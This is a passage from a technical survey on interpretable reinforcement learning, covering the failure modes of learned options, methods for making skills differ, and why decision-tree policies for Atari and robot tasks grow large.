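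On the original task, which rewards only reaching the goal, learned termination shortened episodes by 12 to 24% with two options and lengthened them by 11 to 37% with eight. These figures come from the last 100 training episodes, when the agents were still exploring. In versions with neural networks, learned termination did not consistently shorten or lengthen episodes.

The real trouble was inside the options. Each option converts its preferences $w$ into probabilities by

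$$\pi_o(a \mid s) \propto e^{w_o(s,a)/\tau}$$

with the temperature $\tau$ set to 0.001. Dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any difference. Suppose an option starts with a probability of 0.25 for each of four moves. If one move then looks better than the option's average by just 0.008, a single update raises its probability to about 0.71. An apparent advantage of 0.032 raises it to about 0.999. The agent then almost never tries the other moves, and further updates to the chosen one are close to zero. Early in training the value estimates are mostly uninformed, so the move that wins is close to arbitrary.

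Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis. An option is necrotic in a square if it has committed to a move that no optimal policy would make there. In one noisy version of the grid, a typical option was necrotic in about 59% of squares, whether there was one option or eight. The number of options did affect how often all of them were necrotic in the same square.

| Options | Every option is locked on a wrong move | A working option exists, but the agent prefers a locked one | The agent prefers a working option | Average steps |
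|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 960 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 876 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 51.6% | 509 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 53.4% | 221 |

The extra options therefore worked as backup copies. All eight were wrong together in 3.9% of squares, about what six independent options would give. The figure would have been 1.5% if the eight had failed independently, and 59% if they had always failed in the same squares.

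The share of squares where the agent preferred a working option rose only from 41% to 53%, which seems too little to explain such a large gain in speed. The high-level policy still chose at random 10% of the time, which probably accounts for the mismatch. A random choice can free the agent from a square where at least one option works, but not from a square where none does.

If necrosis was the problem, more exploration inside the options should help more than extra options do. To test this on the original task, Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes and then split each run into two branches. One continued as before, and the other made 10% of its moves at random. With a single option, the exploring branch eventually needed 55 steps instead of 307, and all 350 agents improved. With eight options, exploration slightly increased the number of steps, from 56 to 60, because the spare copies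 had already compensated for most of the damage. When agents explored from the start in the version with a penalty for each step, adding options only made performance worse, from 37 steps with one option to 85 with eight.

These results make it risky to read learned options as distinct skills. All the options in this grid are trained towards the same goal, and the same moves are correct for all of them. An agent that uses option 3 in one room and option 5 in the next may have switched only because option 3 keeps choosing a wrong move in the second room, even though a map coloured by active option would make the two options look specialised. Bacon and colleagues' options did tend to end near doorways, but agents whose options end at every square find the goal just as quickly, so ending near doorways doesn't explain the options' success.

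The grid is very small, and Liu and Jing's test for necrosis requires knowing the correct moves, which are unknown for Seaquest. The temperature is also extremely low, though one of the neural versions used a temperature 500 times higher and still failed with one option until the researchers added exploration. But Bacon and colleagues had already seen their Atari options become deterministic too quickly and had added a penalty against it, so necrosis is probably milder in those options. Liu and Jing also didn't test whether options help when an agent moves on to a new task.

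### Charging the agent for switching

The best-known remedy for options that last a single step is the deliberation cost of Harb and colleagues. They start from the idea that choosing an option takes computation, while following it is nearly free, so the agent should pay a fee $\eta$ whenever an option ends:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t - \eta\, c_t)\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if an option ends and 0 otherwise. In the termination gradient, the penalty adds $\eta$ to the advantage of continuing, so training favours ending an option only if the alternative is better by more than $\eta$. The small constant that Bacon and colleagues added has the same effect but leaves out the penalties for later switches.

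The effect was easy to see in Amidar, where the player walks along a network of passages. Without the switching penalty, options ended at every step. With it, an option typically carried the player along a passage and ended at an intersection, where the player could choose a new direction. This pattern is readable, but it shows where the agent makes choices rather than why it chooses a particular direction.

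But someone has to choose the penalty for switching skills, and the right value depends on the size of the game's rewards. In Hero, an Atari game about rescuing miners, the short-sighted version scored 2,625 without a penalty, 20,100 with a penalty of 0.02, and 13,490 with 0.03. In Asterix, the version that also counts future penalties scored 700 at 0.01 and 8,700 at 0.025. Too high a penalty can also cause the opposite collapse, because the agent then does best by never switching. Liu and Jing call such remedies stopgaps because they counteract the pressure that maximizing return puts on the termination rule without removing it.

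Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, proposed a fee that depends on the situation. It equals the amount by which the active option beats its best alternative, or zero if it doesn't:

$$y(s,o) = \max\Big\{0,\; Q(s,o) - \max_{o' \neq o} Q(s,o')\Big\}$$

In the earlier Seaquest example, surfacing was worth 296 and fighting 100. Ending "surface" while it is active therefore carries a penalty of 196, while ending "fight" carries none. The agent can't learn the penalty by maximising return, because penalties only reduce return and the best penalty would be zero. A separate part of the training therefore fits the penalty to this formula.

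Ammoura and colleagues compared their method with others in a four-room grid, using four options and ten training runs per method. The "duration-based fee" in the table shrinks as an option lasts longer.

| Method | Steps to goal | Times an option ended | Changes of option | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 26.6 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Fixed fee of 0.01 | 30.2 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
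| Duration-based fee | 68.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
| Opportunity cost | 19.1 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The duration-based fee produced by far the longest options but the worst routes, so longer options are not necessarily better. The opportunity-cost method produced the shortest routes, but its options lasted only three steps on average, which makes them too short to name easily.

They also tested agents in Pinball, where the agent steers a ball through a maze, and moved the goal after 250 episodes. In the next ten episodes, the opportunity-cost agents succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed fee. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 27 and 38 percentage points. The method relies on accurate value estimates, and Ammoura and colleagues leave open whether its training always converges.

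The drop in endings overstates the benefit to a person reading the log. If the agent ends an option that is clearly the best, a high-level policy that picks the best option will choose it again. The new penalty mainly discourages these endings, which don't change the option. Endings fell by 61% compared with the agent that had no penalty, but changes of option fell by only a third. The penalty is also zero when two options are equally good, so it does nothing to separate options that overlap. Ammoura and colleagues say their results give no evidence that the options specialise in a meaningful way.

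### Making overlapping skills differ

Overlap is easy to miss because options that behave almost identically can still look specialised. When Hyun and colleagues trained an ordinary option-critic agent on Hero, it used two of its options 97% of the time. In the same state, these two options gave nearly the same action probabilities. Yet when the researchers plotted the network's internal representation of each state, coloured by the active option, the colours fell into separate regions.

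To measure this, Hyun and colleagues used the Hellinger distance, which compares two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_a \left(\sqrt{P_a} - \sqrt{Q_a}\right)^2}$$

The distance between two options is 0 if their action probabilities are identical and 1 if they never choose the same action. If one option goes up and down equally often and the other goes up 90% of the time and down 10%, the distance is 0.32.

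They then added the average distance between options to the training objective, to reward the agent for keeping them apart. In Seaquest the distance rose from 0.29 to 0.93, while the average score hardly changed (1,688 to 1,724). But one option still ran 100% of the time. Training had pushed the three unused options away from it, which doesn't help explain how the agent plays.

The method did better on some simulated robots. A hopping robot that had used only one option began to use three. For a swimming robot, whose reward combines moving forward with saving effort, one option specialised in moving forward. Hyun and colleagues still concluded that they had not managed to interpret the options.

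Requiring skills to differ in every state can also conflict with sensible play. When a Seaquest submarine is almost out of oxygen, every skill should make it surface, but the distance term still rewards skills for acting differently.

Kamat and Precup took more account of where skills should differ. They mixed the game's reward $R$ with a bonus for options whose action probabilities diverge,

$$R' = (1-\tau)\,R + \tau\, R_{\text{bonus}}$$

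where $\tau$ here sets the weight of the bonus. They also replaced the rule for ending options. Under their rule, an option is more likely to end in states where the options differ more than usual, because those are the states where the choice matters. On several simulated robots, ordinary option-critic came to rely on one of its two options, while the new method kept both in use and earned more reward. In the four-room grid, it also recovered faster when the goal moved.

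The drawback was slower learning at first, since the agent had to train two useful options instead of one. The bonus is also based only on actions, so two options that reach the same diver from different sides can count as diverse, even though a person would probably call both "rescue".

Another approach is to limit where each option is available. *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) does this in effect by training each option to attend to different parts of the observation. That could reduce errors like the one in Liu and Jing's experiment, where the agent passed over a working option. The paper reports that its options were also easier to interpret.

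### Changing one thing at a time

Skills that are active, long-lasting and clearly different can still be awkward to use and explain. Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent learning to control a car's speed, steering and headlights. Suppose one number selects the skill. Skill 17 might mean driving fast to the left with the lights off, and skill 18 driving slowly to the right with the lights on. To turn on only the lights, the high-level policy has to search for another skill with the same speed and steering, which may not exist.

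The DUSDi method replaces the single number with a separate component for each part, or factor, of the state. For the car, $z^1$ would control speed, $z^2$ steering and $z^3$ the headlights. The agent can then change $z^3$ without changing the other two. All the components act at the same time, so the car can brake and turn together.

Like DIAYN, the method trains skills before the agent has a task, by rewarding it when its skill can be recognised from the state. The difference is a penalty for side effects:

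$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ I(S^i; Z^i) - \lambda\, I(S^{\neg i}; Z^i) \Big]$$

Here $S^i$ is the factor that component $Z^i$ should control, $S^{\neg i}$ is everything else in the state, and $I$ is mutual information. For headlights, the first term is large if the lights reveal the value of $z^3$, and the second is large if the car's speed and steering reveal it too.

Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 in all their experiments. They keep it below 1 because some side effects are unavoidable. For instance, a robot that uses a tool to move an object also has to move the tool.

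In training, two predictors per component try to guess its value, one from the right factor and one from the rest of the state. The reward for component $i$ is

$$r^i = \log q(z^i \mid s^i) - \lambda \log q(z^i \mid s^{\neg i})$$

Suppose the speed component has five possible values. If the correct value can be predicted from the car's speed with probability 0.9, but only at chance (0.2) from the rest of the state, the reward is −0.11 + 0.16 = 0.05. If it can also be predicted from steering and headlights with probability 0.9, the reward falls to about −0.09. If neither speed nor the rest of the state predicts it better than chance, the reward is −1.45. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the agent therefore gains far more from controlling speed recognisably than from avoiding side effects.

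Adding up many such rewards makes learning noisy, so Hu and colleagues estimate a separate value function for each component. This made little difference in their simplest environment but helped a lot in the more complex ones. A high-level policy then learns each new task by choosing a value for every component and holding those values for 50 steps.

A test of whether the components had separate effects compared DUSDi with a version of DIAYN that had the same components but no reward for separating them. A disentanglement score of 1 means that each component affects a single factor. The informativeness score measures how well the skill predicts which states the agent will visit.

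| Environment | Disentanglement: DUSDi | Disentanglement: DIAYN version | Informativeness: DUSDi | Informativeness: DIAYN version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving and shooting on a flat surface | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Ten agents, each with its own station | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Household robot | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

In scores averaged over three training runs, the DIAYN skills were almost as predictable as the DUSDi skills, but the components of the DIAYN skills had almost no separate effects. Skills can therefore be easy to tell apart even when they are thoroughly entangled.

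Hu and colleagues then tested the skills on 13 tasks. When an agent had to control several things together, DUSDi learned faster and got more reward than DIAYN, and it beat the other methods on most tasks. The household robot, for example, had to read instructions from a screen and switch appliances on or off with a remote control. On a simulated walking robot, whose tasks only required moving its body from place to place, DUSDi did about as well as existing methods. Hu and colleagues had expected this, because separate components help little when there is only one thing to control.

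The gains come partly from the agent having less to try out. Three components of five values each give 125 combinations, but if the components are independent, five trials are enough to see every value of every component once. Ten such components give nearly 10 million combinations, so many that the researchers limited the ordinary DIAYN agent to 4,096 skills.

All of this depends on a state that is already divided into factors, such as the household robot's location, the state of the appliances and the objects in view. Images aren't divided this way, so to get DUSDi to work from images on two of the ten-agent tasks, Hu and colleagues first trained a separate network to extract the objects.

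### Separate skills without recognisable meanings

Most of a component's meaning also comes from the factors. We know that $z^1$ controls the car's speed because the designers assigned speed to it. If they had divided the state into 40 joint angles, DUSDi could have learned 40 well-separated components of little interest to a reader. Even with sensible factors, the label covers only what a component controls. Value 4 of the speed component might mean a fast car, a slow one or one that keeps speeding up and slowing down. The training reward depends only on whether the values are distinguishable, so someone still has to watch the car to find out what each value does.

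Disentangling skills can also make them less meaningful to people. A person would recognise "surface" as a skill in Seaquest, but surfacing changes the submarine's depth, its oxygen and sometimes the number of divers aboard, so it is entangled by DUSDi's measure. A set of components that each changed only one of these quantities would score better, if the game allowed it, but would describe the play less well.

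The name "surface" also implies a purpose, which the "up" and "down" options of the earlier Seaquest agent lacked. The objectives in this section reward skills for lasting longer, choosing different actions or affecting different parts of the state, none of which specifies a purpose. To get a skill that reliably means "go up for air", designers usually have to specify that purpose themselves, for instance by writing a separate reward for it.

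## Why decision trees grow large on raw state features

Another way to get readable reasons is to replace the neural network with a decision tree that chooses every action. A decision-tree policy begins with a yes-or-no test on the state, such as "is the ball's horizontal position at most 60?" Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds an action. Every state leads to exactly one leaf, and a tree with $L$ leaves has $L-1$ tests. The sequence of tests and answers that leads to a leaf is called a path, and it explains the action.

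One path in the Pong tree that Emunds and colleagues reprint has only three tests. The tree uses rescaled coordinates rather than pixels, and measures vertical positions from the top of the screen. The tests are that the ball's previous horizontal position is above 1.24, that the paddle's vertical position minus the ball's is at most −0.54, and that the same difference is also at most −0.88. The leaf's action is the joystick setting "left", which moves the paddle down in this game. In plain English, the path is "if the ball was near the agent's side and the paddle is well above it, move the paddle down."

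Anyone can follow such a path, but a tree may need a great many of them, especially if each test uses only one raw state feature. Rudin and colleagues recommend decision trees for tables of data in which every column means something by itself, such as a patient's age or number of past strokes. But we can't use a ball's height to decide whether to move the paddle up or down until we compare it with the paddle's height.

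### One comparison, hundreds of leaves

Suppose the paddle should move up if the ball's coordinate $b$ is below its own coordinate $p$, and otherwise stay still. Both coordinates are whole numbers from 1 to $n$. If each test uses only one coordinate, every leaf covers a range of ball positions combined with a range of paddle positions, which is a rectangle on a grid with $b$ along one side and $p$ along the other.

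In the $n$ states where the ball and paddle are level, the paddle should stay. No leaf can contain two of these states. For example, a leaf that contained $(b,p) = (3,3)$ and $(5,5)$ would also contain $(3,5)$, where the paddle should move up. There are also $n-1$ states where the ball's coordinate is lower by exactly one, and the paddle should move up. These need separate leaves too, since a leaf that contained $(3,4)$ and $(5,6)$ would also contain $(5,4)$, where the paddle should stay. The number of leaves is therefore

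$$L \;\ge\; n + (n-1) = 2n-1$$

which is 31 for 16 positions and 319 for 160. A tree that can test whether $b - p < 0$ needs only two leaves.

A large tree can still have short paths, however. One way to build it is to halve the range of ball positions, then the range of paddle positions. If the ball and paddle are in different halves, the answer is settled. If they are in the same half, the tree repeats the procedure there. When $n$ is a power of two, the number of leaves $L(n)$ and the longest path $D(n)$ are

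$$L(n) = 2L(n/2) + 2 = 3n - 2, \qquad D(n) = D(n/2) + 2 = 2\log_2 n$$

with $L(1) = 1$ and $D(1) = 0$. The table compares this tree with three others for 16 positions. The averages assume that all combinations of positions are equally likely.

| How the tree works | Leaves | Most tests for one decision | Average tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the difference | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Checks positions one at a time, starting from 1 | 31 | 30 | 11.2 |
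| Finds the ball by halving, then checks the paddle once | 31 | 5 | 4.9 |
| Halves both ranges in turn | 46 | 8 | 3.8 |

The third tree is as small as a tree with single-coordinate tests can be, and it reaches any decision in at most five tests. With 160 positions, a tree of this kind has 319 leaves but never needs more than nine tests. A person could easily check any one decision, such as "the ball is at 83 and the paddle's coordinate is above 83, so move up". But the general rule does not appear anywhere in the tree, so they would have to infer it from all 319 leaves together.

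An agent may not need the exact rule. If we group the 160 positions into 16 bands of ten and compare only the bands, the tree needs just 31 leaves. It makes the wrong choice in 720 of the 25,600 combinations, or 2.8%, all when the ball and paddle are close together. The paddle in Pong is tall enough that some of these mistakes would do no harm. The earlier calculation therefore gives the number of leaves needed to copy the rule exactly, and a tree that plays well could be smaller.

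In practice, the approximation has not worked well on Atari games. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained trees to imitate neural agents that played from object lists. Trees with single-coordinate tests scored far below the neural agents, even with many tests.

### Many possible actions

Actions can also make a tree grow, because each leaf holds one fixed action. Suppose a robot's joint needs torques anywhere between −1 and 1, and the tree must get within 0.05 of the right one. A leaf with a torque of 0.35 covers torques from 0.30 to 0.40, an interval of length 0.1. The whole range has length 2, so the tree needs at least 20 leaves.

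A robot with six joints needs six torques at once. If these vary independently and a single tree has to supply them all, it needs at least

$$20^6 = 64{,}000{,}000$$

leaves. Some path must then contain at least 26 tests, which a patient person could still follow, but nobody could read the tree. Six separate trees would need only 120 leaves in total, although a reader would have to combine their outputs to know how the robot will move.

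Real robots usually need far fewer combinations, because their joints move in coordination. Kohler and colleagues tested trees on simulated robots, using at most 64 nodes (tests and leaves together). A tree that size has about 32 leaves, so the robot can apply only about 32 combinations of torques. That was enough to match the neural policy on HalfCheetah, a running robot with six joints. But the trees failed on Walker2d, which also has six joints, and on Hopper, which has three, so the number of joints doesn't explain the failures. A more likely reason is that Walker2d and Hopper fall over if their torques are slightly wrong.

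Choosing low-level actions can't be the only reason symbolic policies become unreadable. Emunds and colleagues argue that this is the reason, and they use rules to choose skills instead. But the Pong tree they reprint is long even though the Pong agent has only three useful moves.

### SCoBots

If the trouble is that a tree can't easily compare two coordinates, we can do the comparison first and give the tree the result. Delfosse and colleagues did this in Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, the agents that had picked up the Pong shortcut. The policy has three steps:

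$$s_t \;\rightarrow\; \Omega_t \;\rightarrow\; \Gamma_t \;\rightarrow\; a_t$$

Here $s_t$ stands for the recent frames, $\Omega_t$ for the object list, $\Gamma_t$ for the relations that a fixed set of functions computes from that list, and $a_t$ for the action. Delfosse and colleagues first train a small neural network to perform the last step by reinforcement learning, then distil the network into a decision tree. A follow-up, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), explains that the tree is necessary because people can understand the first two steps from their outputs alone, but can understand the last only if they can read how it chooses the action.

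The relations can make a decision easy to read. In Skiing, where the player steers between pairs of flags, one path has the agent steer right if the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

Delfosse and colleagues report that their agents did at least as well as pixel-based neural agents on all nine Atari games they tested, and slightly better on five. However, people had helped these agents by removing inputs they considered irrelevant and, in some games, by adding rewards. In Skiing, the agents scored −6,530 with this help. Without it they scored −23,004, the same as the pixel-based agents, so the improvement in that game came from the help rather than the tree.

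In Kangaroo, agents got high scores without completing the level. They stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys for points instead of climbing to the captive joey. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the joey, and the guided agents then completed the level. This reward was easy to write because the agent's object list already included its own position and the joey's.

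Delfosse and colleagues also suggest that their Pong agent relied on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball because the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a steadier cue. Removing the opponent from the object list did not lower the agent's average score in the normal game, which was 17.2 before and 17.5 after. The corrected agent won by returning the ball at steep angles, which made it hard for the opponent to reach.

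They also tested how much the relations mattered by removing them. The neural versions of the agents got noticeably worse on only one of the nine games, but the trees got worse on six. A network can compute the difference between two inputs by giving one a positive weight and the other a negative weight, while a tree with single-coordinate tests needs many leaves to approximate it, as in the calculation above.

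### The Pong tree in full

Delfosse and colleagues illustrate their trees with single paths, which look simple. Emunds and colleagues print a whole SCoBots tree for Pong in an appendix, as an example of a symbolic policy that people find hard to interpret. The tree has 31 tests and 32 leaves, and its longest path has ten tests.

Missing relations can't be the main reason for the tree's size, since 17 of its 31 tests already compare two quantities. Four of the tests are useless because both outcomes lead to the same action. One of them checks how the opponent's paddle has moved, but the agent moves its paddle up either way. Removing these four would leave 27 tests and change none of the agent's moves.

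Pong can be played well with a smaller tree than this. Kohler and colleagues trained trees with as few as 16 nodes, or about seven tests, that outscored the neural agent they imitated. A tree distilled from a network may also copy behavior that doesn't affect the score, such as where the paddle drifts while the ball is moving away. How small a tree can get without losing score depends a good deal on the training and pruning method, which the next section covers.

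The full tree is also harder to interpret than a single path suggests. Of its 31 tests, 26 mention the ball and only five mention the opponent, so someone who skimmed it would probably conclude that the agent relies mainly on the ball. But counting mentions is a poor way to find a shortcut, because a test near the top affects nearly every decision, while one near the bottom may rarely be used. Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut by following the path for a particular state, possibly in a different tree.

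### Tests that aren't part of the reason

Even a test that is useful elsewhere in the tree may be irrelevant to a particular decision. One branch of the Pong tree covers states where the paddle's vertical position minus the ball's is at most −0.63. There, the tree tests the ball's previous horizontal position. If that is at most −0.05, the paddle moves down. Otherwise, the tree tests the vertical difference again, and the paddle also moves down if the difference is at most −0.80. On this second path, the ball's previous horizontal position makes no difference to the decision, but it still appears among the conditions that a reader would take as the explanation.

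Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, studied this problem in trees that classify data. Suppose a path has conditions $C_1, \dots, C_k$ and leads to action $a$. A subset $E$ of the conditions is enough to explain the action if every state that meets them gets the same action:

$$\forall s: \;\; \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in E} C_i(s)\Big] \;\rightarrow\; \pi(s) = a$$

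The path is redundant if it contains more conditions than this requires. (Izza and colleagues consider only single-feature tests, and they keep or drop all of a path's conditions on a feature together.)

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives the example of a tree for finished games of tic-tac-toe, built by a program designed to find the best small trees. One path tests the centre square and all four corners. Once we know that the bottom-right and top-right corners both hold an X, the other three squares can't change the tree's answer, so two of the five tests are enough. The paper reports a path with a redundant test even in a textbook tree that has just two tests.

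A better training method can't always prevent this. Izza and colleagues prove it with a function that is true if any one of $m$ conditions is true. In Seaquest, such a rule might be "turn away if any of the 12 sharks is close". A tree with one test per shark has to check them in some order. If only the last shark checked is close, the path contains 12 tests, even though that shark alone is enough reason to turn away. Every order produces a path like this, so even the smallest possible tree contains one.

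The share of redundant paths varies a lot between trees. Izza and colleagues used a commercial tool designed for interpretability to train trees at most six tests deep on a wide range of datasets. No paths were redundant on a dataset of handwritten digits, but 86% were on one about cars. In published examples of trees that other researchers had optimised for small size, between 55% and 75% of paths were redundant.

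A program can shorten an explanation quickly. It takes the features on a path one at a time, checks whether the tree could reach a different answer if that feature were free to vary, and drops the feature if not. The same procedure would work on a policy tree with single-feature tests, because such a tree also classifies states, with one class for each action. The tree itself would stay the same size, though, so someone reading it without the program would still see every test.

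### Moving the work into the tests

Delfosse and colleagues chose their relations by hand. The alternative is to let the training method combine features. A test on a single feature is axis-parallel, meaning that it cuts the space of states along a line parallel to one of the axes. An oblique test can cut at an angle. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg (1994), in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, define it as

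$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i x_i + a_{d+1} > 0$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_d$ are the features and the method learns the coefficients $a_i$. The paddle rule is the special case $p - b > 0$. Murthy and colleagues describe how an axis-parallel tree has to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase, while an oblique tree can capture it in one test.

But they also warn that an oblique tree with fewer leaves may contain more information overall, because each test is more complicated. A Seaquest state has roughly 180 numbers, so a single oblique test could have 180 coefficients. A person working through it by hand might well prefer a few dozen simple tests. Oblique tests are also much harder to find. For 100 examples with eight features, there are at most 800 axis-parallel splits but up to 48 trillion oblique ones.

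Kohler and colleagues compromised by letting each test use either one feature or the difference between two. With 64 nodes, their trees matched or beat the neural agents on six of eight Atari games, though none matched the neural agent on Tennis. They argue that these tests stay easy to understand because a difference is usually something familiar, such as the distance between two objects along one axis.

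That is true of many differences, but the method considers every pair of features, including pairs that make no obvious sense together. In the Pong tree that Emunds and colleagues reprint, five of the 17 comparisons subtract a vertical position from a horizontal one or the reverse. Delfosse and colleagues list no relations of this kind, so these comparisons probably come from a method like that of Kohler and colleagues. They may still be meaningful. Two of them compare the ball's horizontal and vertical positions, which could help predict where a ball moving diagonally will end up, but a reader would have to work that out and might be wrong.

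The number of possible tests also grows quickly with the number of features. Seaquest's object list had 172 features, which form 14,706 pairs, and Kohler and colleagues' program ran out of memory. They solved this by removing features that never change during play, which left 54 features and 1,431 pairs.

A tree's size therefore means little unless we also know what its tests are allowed to compute. In an extreme case, a Pong policy could be a tree with one test, "does the neural network give 'up' the highest score?", and two leaves. This tree would make the policy no easier to understand. Rudin and colleagues accordingly treat sparsity, or having few parts, as only one component of interpretability.

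Relations that people choose by hand are less likely to be meaningless, but someone has to know which ones the game requires. Distances and speeds cover much of what is needed in Pong. In Ms. Pac-Man, the straight-line distance to a ghost can be misleading because the object list leaves out the walls. Delfosse and colleagues suggest adding a path-finding algorithm. A tree could then test the distance to the nearest ghost along the shortest open route. This test would be short and readable, but a separate program would have to search the maze to compute the distance.

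## Methods for finding small decision trees that still perform well

A training method may return a large tree even when a much smaller one would perform just as well. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a robot that has to cross a 5-by-5-by-5 grid. A tree that copied the best policy exactly had 68 tests, but they found one with seven tests that earned the same return. So the training method may account for some of the size that makes trees hard to read.

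### Imitating a network with VIPER

The usual way to get a tree is distillation, and the best-known algorithm for it is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It starts from a trained network, the teacher, that can estimate the value of every action. It then repeats four steps, 80 times in the case of Pong:

1. Play ten games and record the states. The teacher plays in the first round, and the latest tree plays in every later round.
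2. Label each state with the teacher's action and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Weight each state by how much a mistake there could cost.
4. Draw a sample according to these weights and fit a new tree to it.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in testing.

The tree has to play in step 1 because its mistakes lead to states that the teacher would never reach. If the data came only from the teacher's games, the tree would have no examples of how to recover. The weight in step 3 is the difference between the teacher's value for the state and its value for the worst action there:

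$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Suppose the ball in Pong is far away, and the teacher's values for the three moves are 0.80, 0.79 and 0.79, so the weight is 0.01. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values might be 0.80, −0.20 and −0.20, so the weight is 1. The second state will then appear in the sample 100 times as often as the first.

An exact formula for the return that a tree $\pi$ loses compared with the teacher $\pi^*$ explains both choices. Without discounting, it is

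$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \Big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, \pi(s_t))\Big)\right]$$

The expectation is taken over the states that the tree visits, and it measures how much reward the tree's mistakes lose, not how many it makes. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor where the largest reward is down a side passage near the left end and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher in every state but one, yet it misses the passage and earns nothing, while one that always goes right earns nearly the maximum despite disagreeing with the teacher almost everywhere.

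In 2018, VIPER's weighting made trees for Atari Pong about ten times smaller. The input was a handful of numbers describing the ball and paddle, and the smallest tree with a perfect score of 21 had 769 nodes with weighting and 7,967 without. A score of 20 took only 127 nodes with weighting, so most of the larger tree's nodes were needed only for the last point. Tree size also varied widely between tasks. One version of cart-pole needed a single test, while a tree for the running robot HalfCheetah had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, against 4,189 for its teacher.

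A tree can score well and still have a fault. In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, a 31-node tree played 50 games perfectly. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed the fault, and the solver proved that the new tree never loses.

### Why the best imitation may not be the best small tree

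VIPER works well when the tree is large enough to copy its teacher. Vos and Verwer tested it on trees too small to do this, with a maximum depth of three, which allows seven tests and eight leaves. They compared it with a program that searches directly for the tree with the highest return.

The search program's trees did much better than VIPER's on a 12-by-12 frozen lake, where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The ice is slippery, so an agent that tries to go up may slide left or right instead. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best unrestricted policy scores 1, the search program's trees scored 0.68 and VIPER's scored 0.19.

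The teacher often crosses the right side of the lake, so VIPER used some of its eight leaves to copy the moves there. But the small tree rarely reached that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. Playing longer would not solve this, because VIPER's weights come from the teacher's values, which are calculated as if the teacher will also make all the later moves. A route that works well for a policy that handles every square correctly can work badly for a tree with only eight leaves.

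The teacher's choice of actions can sometimes prevent a method from finding a tiny tree that would perform perfectly. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, use a grid of four cells with the goal at the bottom right. The agent earns reward for every action it takes in the goal cell. A tree with one test performs perfectly by going right if the agent is in the left column and down otherwise.

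All actions in the goal cell earn the same reward, so a teacher can take any of them. If it goes left there, it uses three different actions in the grid. A tree with one test has only two leaves, so it cannot reproduce all three. Every teacher played perfectly, but how it chose between equally good actions affected the results. VIPER almost always found the best one-test tree when the teacher chose at random, and did so much less often when the teacher chose the first action on a fixed list.

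### Training the tree itself

The alternative is to train the tree to maximize return, without a teacher. Networks learn through many small adjustments, but this is difficult with a tree because a small change to a threshold usually has no effect on the tree's actions until some state switches branches, which can change the action abruptly.

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, get around this with soft tests. A soft test computes a number between 0 and 1:

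$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta^{\top} x - \varphi)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of state features, $\beta$ their weights, $\varphi$ the threshold and $\alpha$ the steepness. The policy follows both branches and mixes their outputs. If $\mu$ is 0.7, the "true" branch's action probabilities get 70% of the weight and the "false" branch's get 30%. Every parameter now has a gradual effect, so the tree can learn the way a network does.

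A soft tree is barely easier to read than a network, since every test may involve every feature and every leaf contributes to every action. After training, Silva and colleagues therefore convert it to a hard tree, in which each test keeps only the feature with the largest weight and each leaf keeps only its most likely action.

Converting a soft test to a hard one can change the policy a great deal. Suppose a test for Pong has a weight of 1 on the paddle's coordinate and −0.9 on the ball's, with a threshold of 0. With the paddle at 50 and the ball at 80, the weighted sum is −22, so the soft test is almost entirely false. The hard version keeps only the paddle's coordinate and checks whether it is above 0, which is always true. The tree therefore takes the other branch and no longer compares the paddle's position with the ball's.

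Silva and colleagues report that their soft trees matched or beat neural networks on all their tasks, and that the hard versions received up to seven times as much reward as trees trained on batches of data. But Vos and Verwer left the method out of their comparison because its hard trees did no better than random play on their problems.

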